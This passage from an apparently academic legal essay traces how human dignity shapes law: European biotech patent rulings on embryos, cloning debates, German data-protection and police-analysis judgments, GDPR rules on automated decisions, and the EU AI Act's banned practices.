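At its parliament's request, the Netherlands asked the European Court of Justice to annul the directive. The European Patent Office's *Judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities* (2002) reproduces the October 2001 ruling in *Netherlands v Parliament* (C-377/98). The Netherlands argued, among other things, that the terms "public order" and "morality" were so vague that they breached legal certainty. The Court accepted that these terms leave national authorities wide scope. But it held that the directive's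 four examples limit that scope by giving guidance that general patent law lacks, and so endorsed listing examples as a remedy for vagueness.

The Dutch government also argued that patents on isolated parts of the body reduce living human matter to a means to an end. The Court recognised human dignity as a fundamental right that EU laws must respect, but found that the directive did not violate it. According to the summary in the case database Law and Pluralism, the directive is strict enough to keep the human body "unavailable and inalienable". Article 5(1) bars patents on the body itself at every stage of its development, and Article 6 bars patents on the worst uses.

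Article 5(2) nevertheless allows a patent on a gene that someone has isolated by a technical process, even if it is identical to the natural gene. The Court answered that the patent covers only the invention and does not extend to the gene in anyone's body. Nobody who carries the gene loses any control over their own body, so it is hard to see who is being treated as an object. People who think human genes should belong to nobody will still find the Court's answer weak.

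### When "human embryo" decided the case

In 1997 the German neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle applied for a patent on nerve cell precursors made from embryonic stem cells, which he hoped would help treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. At the time, scientists obtained the stem cells by destroying embryos a few days old. Greenpeace challenged the patent, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice what "human embryo" means in the EU directive on biotechnological inventions.

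The European Court of Justice answered in *Brüstle* (C-34/10) in October 2011. It said it was only interpreting a legal text, not addressing medical or ethical questions. But it read "human embryo" broadly, because the legislature had meant to exclude patents wherever they could affect respect for human dignity. The term covered every fertilised human egg, as well as unfertilised eggs that had received a transplanted nucleus or been stimulated to divide without sperm (parthenogenesis). The Court thought all of these could begin the process of developing into a human being.

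It also held that using embryos for research counts as industrial or commercial use once someone seeks a patent on it. An invention is also unpatentable if it starts from cells that somebody else obtained by destroying embryos, even if the patent application doesn't describe that destruction. The German court later upheld Brüstle's patent in a narrower form that excluded cells obtained by destroying embryos.

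A second case tested the definition. International Stem Cell Corporation, an American company, applied for British patents on stem cells from eggs activated by parthenogenesis. Such eggs divide for several days but cannot develop to term, because development requires some genes that work only when inherited from the father. The British patent office refused the applications because of *Brüstle*.

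In December 2014, in *International Stem Cell* (C-364/13), the European Court held that an unfertilised egg that starts to develop is a human embryo only if it has the inherent capacity to develop into a human being. The Court explained that in *Brüstle* it had relied on submissions that such eggs had this capacity. It left the national court to determine whether they do, based on the science.

The inventions in the two cases had similar medical uses, but no judge had to weigh those uses against dignity, because the outcome depended on a biological fact about the cells. That made the law more predictable for stem cell companies, which could test what their eggs could do, but it did not remove the moral disagreement. Anyone who thinks a fertilised egg acquires dignity only much later lost the argument in *Brüstle*, when the Court chose a wide definition of "embryo".

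The table shows how this worked for several listed acts.

| Listed act | What the list settled | What it left to a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning human beings | A good purpose, such as helping an infertile couple, is no excuse | Whether a cloned embryo is already a human being |
| Changing the germ line | No patent, even on a cure for a hereditary disease | Whether replacing DNA outside the cell nucleus counts |
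| Commercial use of embryos | No patent on products that require destroying them | What an embryo is |
| Financial gain from the body | Nobody may sell a kidney, however willing | Where compensation for a donor's expenses ends and payment begins |

French law had the same gap. The 1995 guidance acknowledges that the laws do not define "embryo" and states that the embryonic period generally means the eight weeks after implantation. Taken literally, that would exclude every embryo in a laboratory dish, where the new offences apply. The term "human being" in Article 16 is no clearer, and *L'assimilation de l'embryon à l'enfant* (Catherine, 2006) calls it mysterious.

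Embryoids now challenge the definition again. Scientists grow these structures from stem cells, and they imitate parts of an embryo's development. In *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021*, a report by the French parliament's science office, Leseul, Berthet and colleagues (2026) argue that embryoids can probably never be equivalent to embryos, because they do not come from the fusion of egg and sperm and nobody made them in order to have a child.

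This test depends on origin and intention, while the European Court's depends on capacity. If an embryoid could one day develop into a baby, it would be an embryo under the Court's reasoning but not under the French report's. *Brüstle* also covers cloned embryos, which do not come from egg and sperm either. Capacity seems the better test, since what the thing can become is surely what matters morally, but proving capacity may require an experiment that the law forbids.

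### The dignity of humankind

Some of the listed acts have no obvious victim. Suppose a scientist clones a man with his consent, and the child grows up healthy and glad to be alive. The child could hardly complain about the cloning, because without it they would not exist. Supporters of a ban sometimes reply that the act violates the dignity of humankind, a worth that human beings share collectively, even if it wrongs no individual.

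The idea is old. McCrudden quotes Cicero, who considered sensual pleasure unworthy of the dignity of the human race, and Hugo Grotius, who argued in 1625 that even slain enemies deserve burial because leaving them to wild animals would rob them of honours due to "our common nature". In 1994 a French Sénat report described the government's aim as protecting the genetic heritage and, through it, the human species. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" and names reproductive cloning as a practice contrary to dignity.

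The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a more careful version in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He argued that people can regard each other as equals partly because nobody has designed anybody else. Someone whose parents chose their genes may no longer see themselves as the sole author of their life. Critics answer that parents also shape children by sending them to violin lessons or a religious school. Habermas replied that a child can later reject an upbringing but not a genetic programme.

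That reply is fairly good, but it brings back an individual victim, the designed child. The best-known real case also has individual victims. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The twins have an ordinary complaint, that he exposed them to unknown risks for little medical benefit. A Chinese court jailed him for practising medicine illegally, a charge that did not depend on any claim about humankind.

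Another difficulty is that the human genome has no fixed state to preserve, since every child is born with dozens of new mutations. Defenders can reply that deliberate design is wrong, not change as such, but then they must explain why removing the gene for a fatal disease insults the species. Some members of Rueda's team had argued in earlier work that dignity gives no convincing reason to stop the development of genetic technologies. Bioethics is also the field in which critics first called dignity a useless concept.

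Appealing to the dignity of the species is also politically dangerous. Humankind cannot speak for itself, so officials will speak for it, and they may do so against a particular person, such as a woman who wants a child without her family's hereditary disease. If the dignity of the species overrode her equal worth, the word "dignity" would refer to a different concept.

A legislature can protect goods that belong to no one, as it does when it bans the desecration of graves. If the worry is that some people will be born with bought advantages and others without them, that is a serious reason to restrict genetic design. But it is a forecast, which evidence can support or weaken, and it does not obviously justify absolute protection. Such goods are much easier to protect once parliament has created an offence, because a prosecutor then has to prove the act but does not need to find a victim.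 In 1994 the French constitutional judges, who had no such offence to apply, declined to create a principle protecting the genetic inheritance themselves.

### The United Nations vote of 2005

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, which aims at the birth of a child. Hardly any government defended the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too, in which scientists make a cloned embryo and destroy it to obtain stem cells. They considered this a violation of the embryo's dignity. States that permitted such research, including Britain and Belgium, refused. South Korea argued that research cloning affirmed human dignity because it might relieve the suffering of millions of patients.

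After more than three years, the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and on 8 March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and the protection of human life. Supporters of a total ban can read "inasmuch as" to mean "because", while supporters of research can read it to mean "to the extent that" and conclude that cloning compatible with dignity may continue. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to allow research cloning under licence.

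The states agreed about reproductive cloning and could probably have banned it. They failed because some would not ban it without also banning cloning for research. Each side believed that dignity was at stake, so neither could easily compromise. The EU directive avoided this problem by listing what member states agreed on. Its recital 40 records a consensus against human cloning and germ line changes, and the directive left each country to decide whether to allow embryo research.

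### What carries over to AI

Lawmakers can use the same techniques for AI, as the EU did when it put a list of prohibited practices into Article 5 of the AI Act. A closed list is the most useful to a company, since anything not on it is lawful unless another law forbids it. It is also fairer than an open list when the penalty is prison or a large fine. An open list like the one in the patent directive can catch new abuses, but it brings back the uncertainty the list was supposed to remove.

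Closed lists can also block the research needed to improve them. France allows only certain tests on embryos, and parliament decided in 2021 not to add one that counts chromosomes, partly because nobody had shown that it works. Researchers received permission for a clinical trial in 2020, but, as Leseul and colleagues recount, a court decision stopped it in 2024 after opponents argued that the law did not authorise the test. Good studies of the test are still lacking. A legislature that bans an AI practice for lack of evidence should therefore include an exception for supervised research.

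Definitions will probably cause as much trouble for AI as they did for embryos. Suppose a law bans companion chatbots for children. If it defines a companion by how the product is advertised, the company can call it a homework helper. If it defines a companion as any system capable of long, affectionate conversation, it covers almost every general-purpose assistant. The European Court faced a similar choice between defining a thing by its purpose and defining it by its capacity. Capacity worked tolerably well for eggs, because very few things in a laboratory can become a human being, but it works badly for language models, which can do many things their makers never planned.

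A law can instead set a numerical limit. Since 2021, French law has allowed researchers to grow embryos for up to 14 days. At roughly that point, the first tissues begin to form and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Any laboratory can comply with this limit. But for decades no one could keep an embryo alive that long in the laboratory, and now that scientists expect to be able to, some want to study the period up to 28 days. Thresholds for AI, such as the amount of computing power used in training, are likely to become outdated much sooner.

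Review clauses are meant to deal with rules that become outdated. The French parliament promised in 1994 to re-examine one of its bioethics laws within five years, but took ten. It revised its bioethics laws again in 2011 and 2021. A committee chairman reminded the Assemblée nationale that Article 41 of the 2021 law gave parliament's science office four years to evaluate the law and gives parliament seven to re-examine it. The office reported in June 2026, about ten months late, and the next revision is due in 2028. France's national ethics committee has held 330 public events with some 20,000 participants and published an opinion meant as a "compass" for the new law, according to its *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026*.

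At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale before the last revision, Mathieu warned deputies that repeated exceptions were moving the law away from the principles of 1994. That is a real loss if the original list was right. But a parliament that may not loosen a list will hesitate to add to it, and an irreversible ban is a bad way to handle a technology that nobody yet understands.

The more serious problem for AI is that law changes slowly. Di Carpegna Brivio describes law as slow-moving compared with digital technology, and French bioethics law is an example. Leseul's team write that the 2021 law's treatment of AI was still rudimentary. Three years later the EU had passed an entire act on AI, and by 2026 the office was already discussing AI agents in medicine. A review every seven years would have come too late for most of these changes.

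Forbidden acts are also harder to list for AI because its uses are more varied. Cloning and organ removal are physical acts that need skilled staff, and French clinics need a permit for many of the procedures concerned, so inspectors know where to look. Software is harder to track because anyone can copy it to a laptop. The same model can draft letters for a benefits office and rank its applicants by suspected dishonesty. A ban on the model would be far too broad, so legislators have to describe who is using it, on whom and for what purpose.

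The French science office faced this problem with devices that record brain activity, which some states have tested to monitor alertness at work or even in schools. Its report considers existing fundamental rights largely sufficient and does not propose a new right to mental dignity. It recommends keeping the ban on implants outside medicine and research, barring non-medical use on minors, and forbidding employers to use neural data to select or profile people. An employer can check whether it is breaking these rules without having to define dignity.

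## People reduced to data: profiling and automated decisions

Authorities and companies mostly use ordinary records, such as addresses, debts and phone numbers, to sort people. German judges have considered since 1969 when collecting or combining such records violates human dignity.

### Two surveys

In the 1960s, Germany's microcensus, a regular survey of a small sample of households, included questions about holiday trips, and a woman who refused to answer them was fined. In her case, the Federal Constitutional Court set a limit that lawyers still cite. As Orwat (2024) summarises it in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, the state may not compulsorily register and catalogue people in their entire personality, because that would treat them as things open to inventory in every respect.

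The Court upheld the holiday questions, which fell far short of that. Trips are part of private life, but other people can observe them, and the statisticians kept the answers anonymous.

The 1983 census went further, requiring every resident to state their religion, main source of income and means of travel to work, among other things. Many people feared that computers would turn the answers into personality profiles. The Federal Constitutional Court (1983) took this fear seriously in its census judgment. The judges concluded that no personal data is insignificant any longer, because computers can store data indefinitely, retrieve it within seconds and combine it with other data. They also thought that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may avoid attracting attention, for instance by staying away from a demonstration.

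The Court therefore recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which lets individuals decide in principle who may learn and use their personal data. It derived this right from Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, which protects the free development of personality, in conjunction with the dignity guarantee in Article 1(1). Dignity alone is absolute, but because the right also rests on Article 2(1), it can be restricted for an overriding public interest if the restriction is proportionate and a clear statute authorises it.

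The Court applied both standards to the census. It found that the questionnaire did not catalogue people in a way that violated dignity, because officials could not compile personality profiles from the answers. It said it would have judged differently if officials could have linked the answers to other authorities' records, for example through a uniform personal identifier. The Court also found the questionnaire proportionate, but demanded extra safeguards, such as not assigning census officials to their own neighbourhoods.

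The court struck down parts of the law because they violated the combined right. One part let municipalities use census answers to correct their registers of residents, and others let statistical offices pass individual data to other authorities. Citizens could not tell who would use their answers or why.

In 2021 parliament made the tax number a common identifier for about fifty public registers, which is the kind of link the 1983 judgment warned about. Parliament added safeguards, including an online service that shows citizens which authorities have exchanged their data. Under the 1983 reasoning, the identifier is acceptable only if those safeguards prevent officials from combining the registers into a profile.

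### The core of private life

The absolute protection of the core of private life, from the 2004 judgment on bugging homes, rests on dignity itself. Orwat draws attention to another passage in that judgment, under which surveillance also violates dignity if it lasts so long and covers so much that it records all of a person's movements and expressions and could become the basis of a personality profile. Police surveillance could therefore violate dignity even if it captured nothing intimate.

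Judges find it hard to decide where the core ends. In 1989 the Constitutional Court had to decide whether a criminal court could use the diary of a man accused of murder. The judges split four to four on whether the diary belonged to the core. A tie does not establish a violation, so the criminal court could use the diary.

AI makes this harder because software can infer intimate facts from data that does not seem intimate. Orwat cites systems that infer emotions, mental states and political leanings. Suppose the police analyse a man's phone records, and the software infers that he is depressed from his shorter calls and sleepless nights. If he had told his wife this in their bedroom, the police could not have used a recording of the conversation. The software inferred the same fact without intruding on any conversation. If the core protects certain facts, the police should have to delete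 the inference, but if it protects certain places and conversations, they may keep it. In the 2004 judgment, the court considered how personal the content was, which favours deletion.

### Police software in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It combined three police databases with phone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access to it, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hesse argued that police had missed valuable warnings held in separate databases, above all during the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU. Hamburg passed a similar law but had not yet used it.

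In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that preventing serious crime more effectively is a legitimate aim and that the software helps. It nevertheless held that the analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data is used, separately from the original collection, because linking old records can produce new knowledge about a person and come close to a full profile. The databases also contained data on witnesses and victims, so someone who once reported a stolen bicycle might attract police attention because their number appears in a suspect's phone.

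The more intrusive such analysis is, the more the law must restrict it. For the most intrusive kind, the police need specific facts that point to an identifiable danger to something as important as life or the security of the state. A tip that two named men have rented a garage and bought explosives would probably be enough, but general experience that gangs blow up more cash machines in winter would not.

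A legislature that wants the police to search before any such danger exists must limit the data and methods in the statute itself. The statute must exclude data from bugged homes and explicitly rule out self-learning systems, whose results officials may be unable to check. The judges were also particularly concerned about software that rates how dangerous an individual is.

Neither state had set such limits for analysis meant to prevent future crimes, which made up about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep using its own under strict conditions until the end of September 2023 at the latest. The power to analyse data to avert an existing danger stayed in force. The judges did not examine whether the laws contained adequate safeguards for AI, because the complainants had not argued that point in enough detail.

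The decision is based on the combined right and applies a proportionality analysis throughout. The table compares it with the earlier cases.

| Decision | What the Court allowed | What it ruled out | Basis of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcensus (1969) | Questions about holiday trips | Cataloguing a whole personality | Dignity |
| Census (1983) | The questionnaire, with extra safeguards | Passing on individual answers for unclear purposes | Free development of personality, with dignity |
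| Bugging of homes (2004) | Recording talk about serious crimes, under strict conditions | Recording the core of private life, or surveillance of everything a person does | Dignity |
| Police analysis (2023) | Analysis in response to an identifiable danger, or within narrow statutory limits | Broad analysis merely to prevent future crimes | Free development of personality, with dignity |

The ban on cataloguing whole personalities stopped neither survey. The combined right has affected more data projects than the ban has, because a complainant can win without proving that the state denied anyone's standing as a subject. But the state can also win if it drafts a narrower law.

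### New police laws since the judgment

*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation since the judgment and reports that constitutional complaints are pending against two of the new provisions. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties litigation group, filed a complaint against Bavaria's law in July 2025. Baden-Württemberg passed its own law in November 2025.

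Federal bills would give the same power to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the bills leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal protection unanswered. When the Bundestag first debated a package of digital powers for the security agencies in July 2026, opponents had collected more than 167,000 signatures, according to *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack, 2026). On 20 October the analysis powers were still planned, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), which summarises the government's answer to a parliamentary question about how the core of private life would be protected.

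Critics think the new laws neglect what the Court said in 2023. Bergemann and Kinz (2026) argue in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* that the judges explained at length how legislators could make analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases to include, but that legislators have made little use of this guidance. Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that merging the data of suspects, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool seriously interferes with people's rights, even before the police run a search. He considers the laws unconstitutional because they set neither time limits nor thresholds for storage. A parliament could meet that objection by adding a deletion period, without deciding what dignity means.

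Software companies must also comply with the EU AI Act. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) expects that police analysis tools will usually count as high-risk systems, which the Act permits subject to requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. The Act bans some kinds of crime prediction and social scoring outright.

### Article 22 and two credit scores

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018 and binds companies as well as most authorities. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan.

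There are three exceptions. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, the person may still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

Article 22 does not mention dignity, but dignity helps to explain it. Orwat cites a commentary by Dammann and Simitis on the article's 1995 predecessor. They thought lawmakers had adopted that provision to prevent computers from judging people's personalities from stored data alone and thereby degrading them to objects of computer operations. Someone who relies on Article 22 does not have to prove such degradation.

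A company can try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to another company. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay, and a bank then decides on the loan. After a bank refused her a loan, a customer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency described its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer would have no way to obtain an explanation, since the bank cannot explain a score it did not calculate and the agency would not have to.

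Under the same judgment, Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This removes one of the weaknesses Orwat describes. Many lawyers had read the article as merely a right to object, which helps only people who know that a decision about them was automated. The broad exceptions remain, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

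In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer's creditworthiness too low. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved.

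The benefits applicant with a fraud score of 86 would do better under these rulings than under the object formula. The city automatically withholds benefits when a score exceeds 80, so Article 22 applies unless a law authorises the practice. Having a clerk click to confirm each suspension would probably not help the city avoid Article 22, because the clerk would still draw strongly on the score. The applicant could also ask how many points each missed appointment had added to her score.

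### Dignity at work

Article 88 is the only article of the GDPR that mentions human dignity. It allows member states to adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. Those rules must include suitable measures to safeguard dignity, with particular attention to transparency, data transfers within a group of companies and monitoring at work.

Teachers in Hesse tested Article 88 of the GDPR after schools began streaming lessons during the pandemic. The education ministry asked for pupils' consent but not for teachers'. For teachers, it relied on a state law that allowed employers to process data where necessary for the job. In March 2023 the European Court of Justice held (C-34/21) that a national rule fails the conditions of Article 88 if it merely repeats the general requirements of the GDPR. Because the state law contained no specific protection, the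 judges did not have to decide what dignity requires when lessons are streamed.

A second case concerned a works agreement, which an employer negotiates with elected staff representatives. A German company had tested the personnel software Workday with real employee data and sent its American parent more of that data than the agreement allowed. In December 2024 the Court held (C-65/23) that such agreements must also satisfy the GDPR's general principles, and that judges may review them fully. Germany's Federal Labour Court then awarded €200 to the employee who had brought the case. With awards this small, Article 88 will affect how agreements are drafted more than it will deter employers.

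The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, including the self-employed. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and the worker can demand a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

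If a courier's rating drops below 4.2 and the app automatically locks her account, the platform could argue under Article 22 of the GDPR that automation was necessary for the contract and offer her a human review afterwards. The Platform Work Directive has no such exception. It requires a person to make the decision, so the automatic lock is unlawful. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision, so a manager who approves 300 deactivations an hour arguably satisfies the wording. However, platforms must also give the people who oversee their automated systems the training and authority to override them.

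### The argument for a human decision-maker

These rules all assume that a human decision gives people something that a correct automated one does not. Put as a claim about dignity, the argument runs as follows:

1. An authority that decides something important about a person must treat that person as a subject.
2. A subject is entitled to be heard before the decision becomes final.
3. A subject is entitled to a judgement about themselves as an individual, and not merely about people who resemble them.
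4. A subject is entitled to reasons that they can understand and dispute.
5. Software cannot hear anyone, judge anyone as an individual or give genuine reasons.
6. A human being must therefore take the decision.

The premise about being heard has the best legal support. The Constitutional Court held in 1959 that individuals must not be mere objects of court proceedings and must have their say before a court decides on their rights. Martini and Nink, whom Orwat quotes to balance his own view, conclude that analysing someone's data does not in itself disregard their standing as a subject. In their view, an automated decision does so only if it harms people without giving them an adequate way to defend themselves.

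The requirement to judge people as individuals is less certain, because the law generalises constantly. For example, a state that refuses driving licences to all 15-year-olds does not check whether a particular 15-year-old drives well. Orwat sets out a more precise test from the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson. A decision treats people as individuals if it gives due weight to reasonably available evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and does not belittle their capacity to choose differently in future. The fraud score does badly on this test because it includes the applicant's three missed appointments but not the fact that she was nursing her dying mother. A human official's decision does equally badly if the official never opens her letter.

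A city could improve the score by giving the software her letters, medical records and family circumstances. But the more data the software has about her, the closer the city comes to compiling the inventory of a whole personality that the 1969 decision forbids. Orwat recognizes this dilemma and proposes that people control the additional data themselves. The applicant could then explain the missed appointments without revealing the rest of her life to the city, although someone with an embarrassing excuse would have to choose between privacy and money.

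Orwat reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's view that people deserve to learn about causes, not just correlations. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires less. If the city tells her that she would have scored 71 with one missed appointment, she knows how to avoid suspicion next time, but not why missed appointments should suggest fraud. A language model could write her a persuasive explanation, but it might have nothing to do with how the score was produced. Officials also sometimes invent their reasons after making a decision.

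The claim about what software cannot do has weakened most over time. A current model can read a ten-page objection at any hour, produce a relevant question and change its recommendation, which is more of a hearing than many applicants get from an overworked office. A defender can still reply that a hearing needs a listener who knows what it is like to run out of money, or that people subject to public power should be able to confront a person who exercises it. The second reply does not depend on how good the software gets, but it supports only a right to reach a responsible official at some point, not a requirement that officials make every decision from the start.

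### When the software makes fewer mistakes

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a city for a benefit, and all of them are entitled to it. Software would wrongly refuse 400 of them, while officials would wrongly refuse 800. Does dignity require the city to use the officials?

Le Moli (2022), in *AI vs Human Dignity*, argues that dignity limits what states may delegate to AI even where the AI performs better, so the law can require human "underperformance". If a refusal by software denies people's standing as subjects, lower error rates cannot justify it, because the protection of dignity is absolute. The Court in 2006 likewise did not weigh the passengers' lives against those of the people on the ground. The applicants also have an interest in how the city treats them, which a payment does not satisfy. However, many of Le Moli's examples concern intrusive monitoring, discrimination and people without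 digital skills. These examples involve defects of particular systems, so they do not show that a human should decide when a system has no such defects.

Those who answer no can also appeal to dignity. Letting officials decide leaves 400 more people without money to live on, and the German constitution protects a subsistence minimum as part of dignity. The aircraft judgment supports the other side less than it first appears to, because the city itself refuses the benefit under both procedures. It is responsible for the additional 400 refusals in a way that a state is not responsible for deaths caused by a hijacker.

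Much depends on what happens after a refusal. If 60% of wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, and the reviewing official makes the usual 8% of mistakes, the official will correct 92% of the wrong refusals reviewed.

| Procedure | Wrongly refused at first | Still wrongly refused at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide, another official reviews | 800 | 358 |
| Software decides, no review | 400 | 400 |
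| Software decides, an official reviews | 400 | 179 |

Software with human review does best, but software without review does worse than officials with review. A city that abolishes reviews because its software is so accurate therefore loses the advantage it expected. People may be less inclined to argue with a computer, but software with review still does better than officials with review as long as more than about 11% of the people the software wrongly refuses ask for a review.

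An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Imagine that 500 of the applicants have irregular earnings and that the software wrongly refuses 200 of them, or 40%. The other 200 errors fall among the remaining 9,500 people. Officials err equally often with everyone, so they would wrongly refuse only 40 of the 500. Although the software is more accurate on average, it wrongly refuses people in this group five times as often as officials would, and telling them about the average does not answer their complaint. If the city sends their applications to officials from the start and leaves the rest to the software, first-round errors fall to 240, fewer than under either method alone.

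Section 31a of the tenth book of the German Social Code allows fully automated decisions only where the case gives no reason for an official to handle it. It also requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the automated procedure would miss.

Dignity therefore probably does not require the less accurate procedure for the first decision, provided that a refused applicant can quickly reach an official who can reverse it. An applicant with no savings needs that review within days. If it takes six weeks and the city pays nothing in the meantime, she will not have money for food while she waits.

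The two answers would conflict directly if the city had to choose between software and officials to issue final refusals. A German authority cannot lawfully make either kind of refusal final, because Article 19(4) of the Basic Law lets anyone whose rights a public authority violates go to court. An applicant in urgent need can ask the judge for an interim order requiring the city to pay.

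## The prohibited practices of the EU AI Act

The rules on automated decisions mostly let authorities and companies use software as long as people can get an explanation and a review. The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in June 2024, contains many similar requirements. But Article 5 bans some practices altogether, and the official reasons for the bans begin with human dignity.

### Where dignity appears

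Recital 28 of the Act justifies the bans as a group. It describes manipulation, exploitation and social control through AI as contrary to the EU's values, and lists respect for human dignity first among those values. Recital 31 adds that social scoring may violate dignity. Recital 29, on manipulation, mentions autonomy and free choice but not dignity.

None of the Act's articles uses the word "dignity". In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an article of general principles that would have required companies to make their best efforts to build AI that respects human dignity. In the final text this principle appears only in recital 27, which is not binding. Companies and complainants therefore do not have to work out what dignity requires.

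The EU could not have based the Act on dignity alone, because it can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it none to protect dignity as such. The Charter does not create that power either (Article 51). According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), most of the bans rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows common rules for the internal market. Article 16 of the same treaty, on data protection, supports the rules on three police uses of AI: live facial recognition, sorting people by their biometric data, and predicting who will commit a crime.

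These powers shape what the bans cover. Article 5 applies to AI systems that someone sells, supplies or uses, so it does not cover a clerk who scores benefit applicants by hand, even if the scoring is degrading.

Bonn could ban a laser game on grounds of dignity partly because no EU legislation had settled the matter. The AI Act sets common rules for the whole market, and under recital 1 member states may restrict AI further only where the Act allows it. It allows stricter national laws on live facial recognition, and laws that protect workers better. A city that wanted to ban emotion tracking of shoppers as an affront to dignity would have to show that the Act allows the ban, or rely on some other field of law.

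Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from parts of EU justice and police policy, and the Commission notes that they may decide not to apply some of the rules based on Article 16. Such opt-outs are normal in EU law, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that an inviolable value requires the bans everywhere.

### Ten bans and their tests

Article 5 originally contained eight bans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026. The table lists the values the recitals mention for each ban, besides the general reference to dignity in recital 28.

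| Practice | Values mentioned | Test in the article | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation and deception | Autonomy; the Commission adds dignity | Material distortion of behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm | None |
| (b) Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Autonomy; the Commission adds dignity | Material distortion of behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm | None |
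| (ba) Intimate images | Dignity, autonomy, integrity, private life | Realistic material showing an identifiable person without explicit consent | Edits that expose nothing more |
| (bb) Child sexual abuse material | Dignity, rights of the child | Definition in a 2011 directive | Lawful purposes under national law, such as police work |
| (c) Social scoring | Dignity, non-discrimination, equality, justice | Bad treatment in an unrelated context, or unjustified or disproportionate treatment | None |
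| (d) Predicting individuals' crimes | Presumption of innocence | Prediction based solely on profiling or personality | Support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| (e) Scraping faces | Privacy | Untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV for a facial recognition database | None |
| (f) Inferring emotions | Non-discrimination, imbalance of power | Use at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
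| (g) Biometric categorisation | None in particular | Inferring race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| (h) Live facial recognition and similar identification | Private life, freedom of assembly | Real-time use by or for the police in public places | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and serious threats |

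Point (f) prohibits a call centre from tracking its employees' moods, but not its customers' moods. Customers have the same dignity as employees, but they can hang up, whereas employees depend on their employer.

The benefits applicant with a fraud score of 86 could rely on the ban on social scoring. The ban can apply even if the city wrote the software itself, since the European Commission treats an authority that builds a system to predict benefit fraud as putting it into service. She could argue that the data on her past moves come from an unrelated context, but the city would reply that a benefits office needs to know where people live. Her better argument is that six weeks without income is disproportionate to three missed appointments. The ban is absolute only once a judge has found the treatment unjustified or disproportionate. To decide that, the judge has to weigh the city's interests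 against hers, which absolute protection of dignity is supposed to rule out.

She might also invoke the ban on predicting crimes, because benefit fraud is a crime and the score comes from profiling. The city would answer that it is checking eligibility and that an investigator examines the facts of each case, but the payment stops before that examination begins.

### "Mere tools" and significant harm

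The Commission bases the bans on manipulation and exploitation on Article 1 of the Charter, in terms close to the German object formula. It wants to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". The ban on manipulation is much narrower than this rationale. An authority has to establish four things:

1. Someone has placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
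2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

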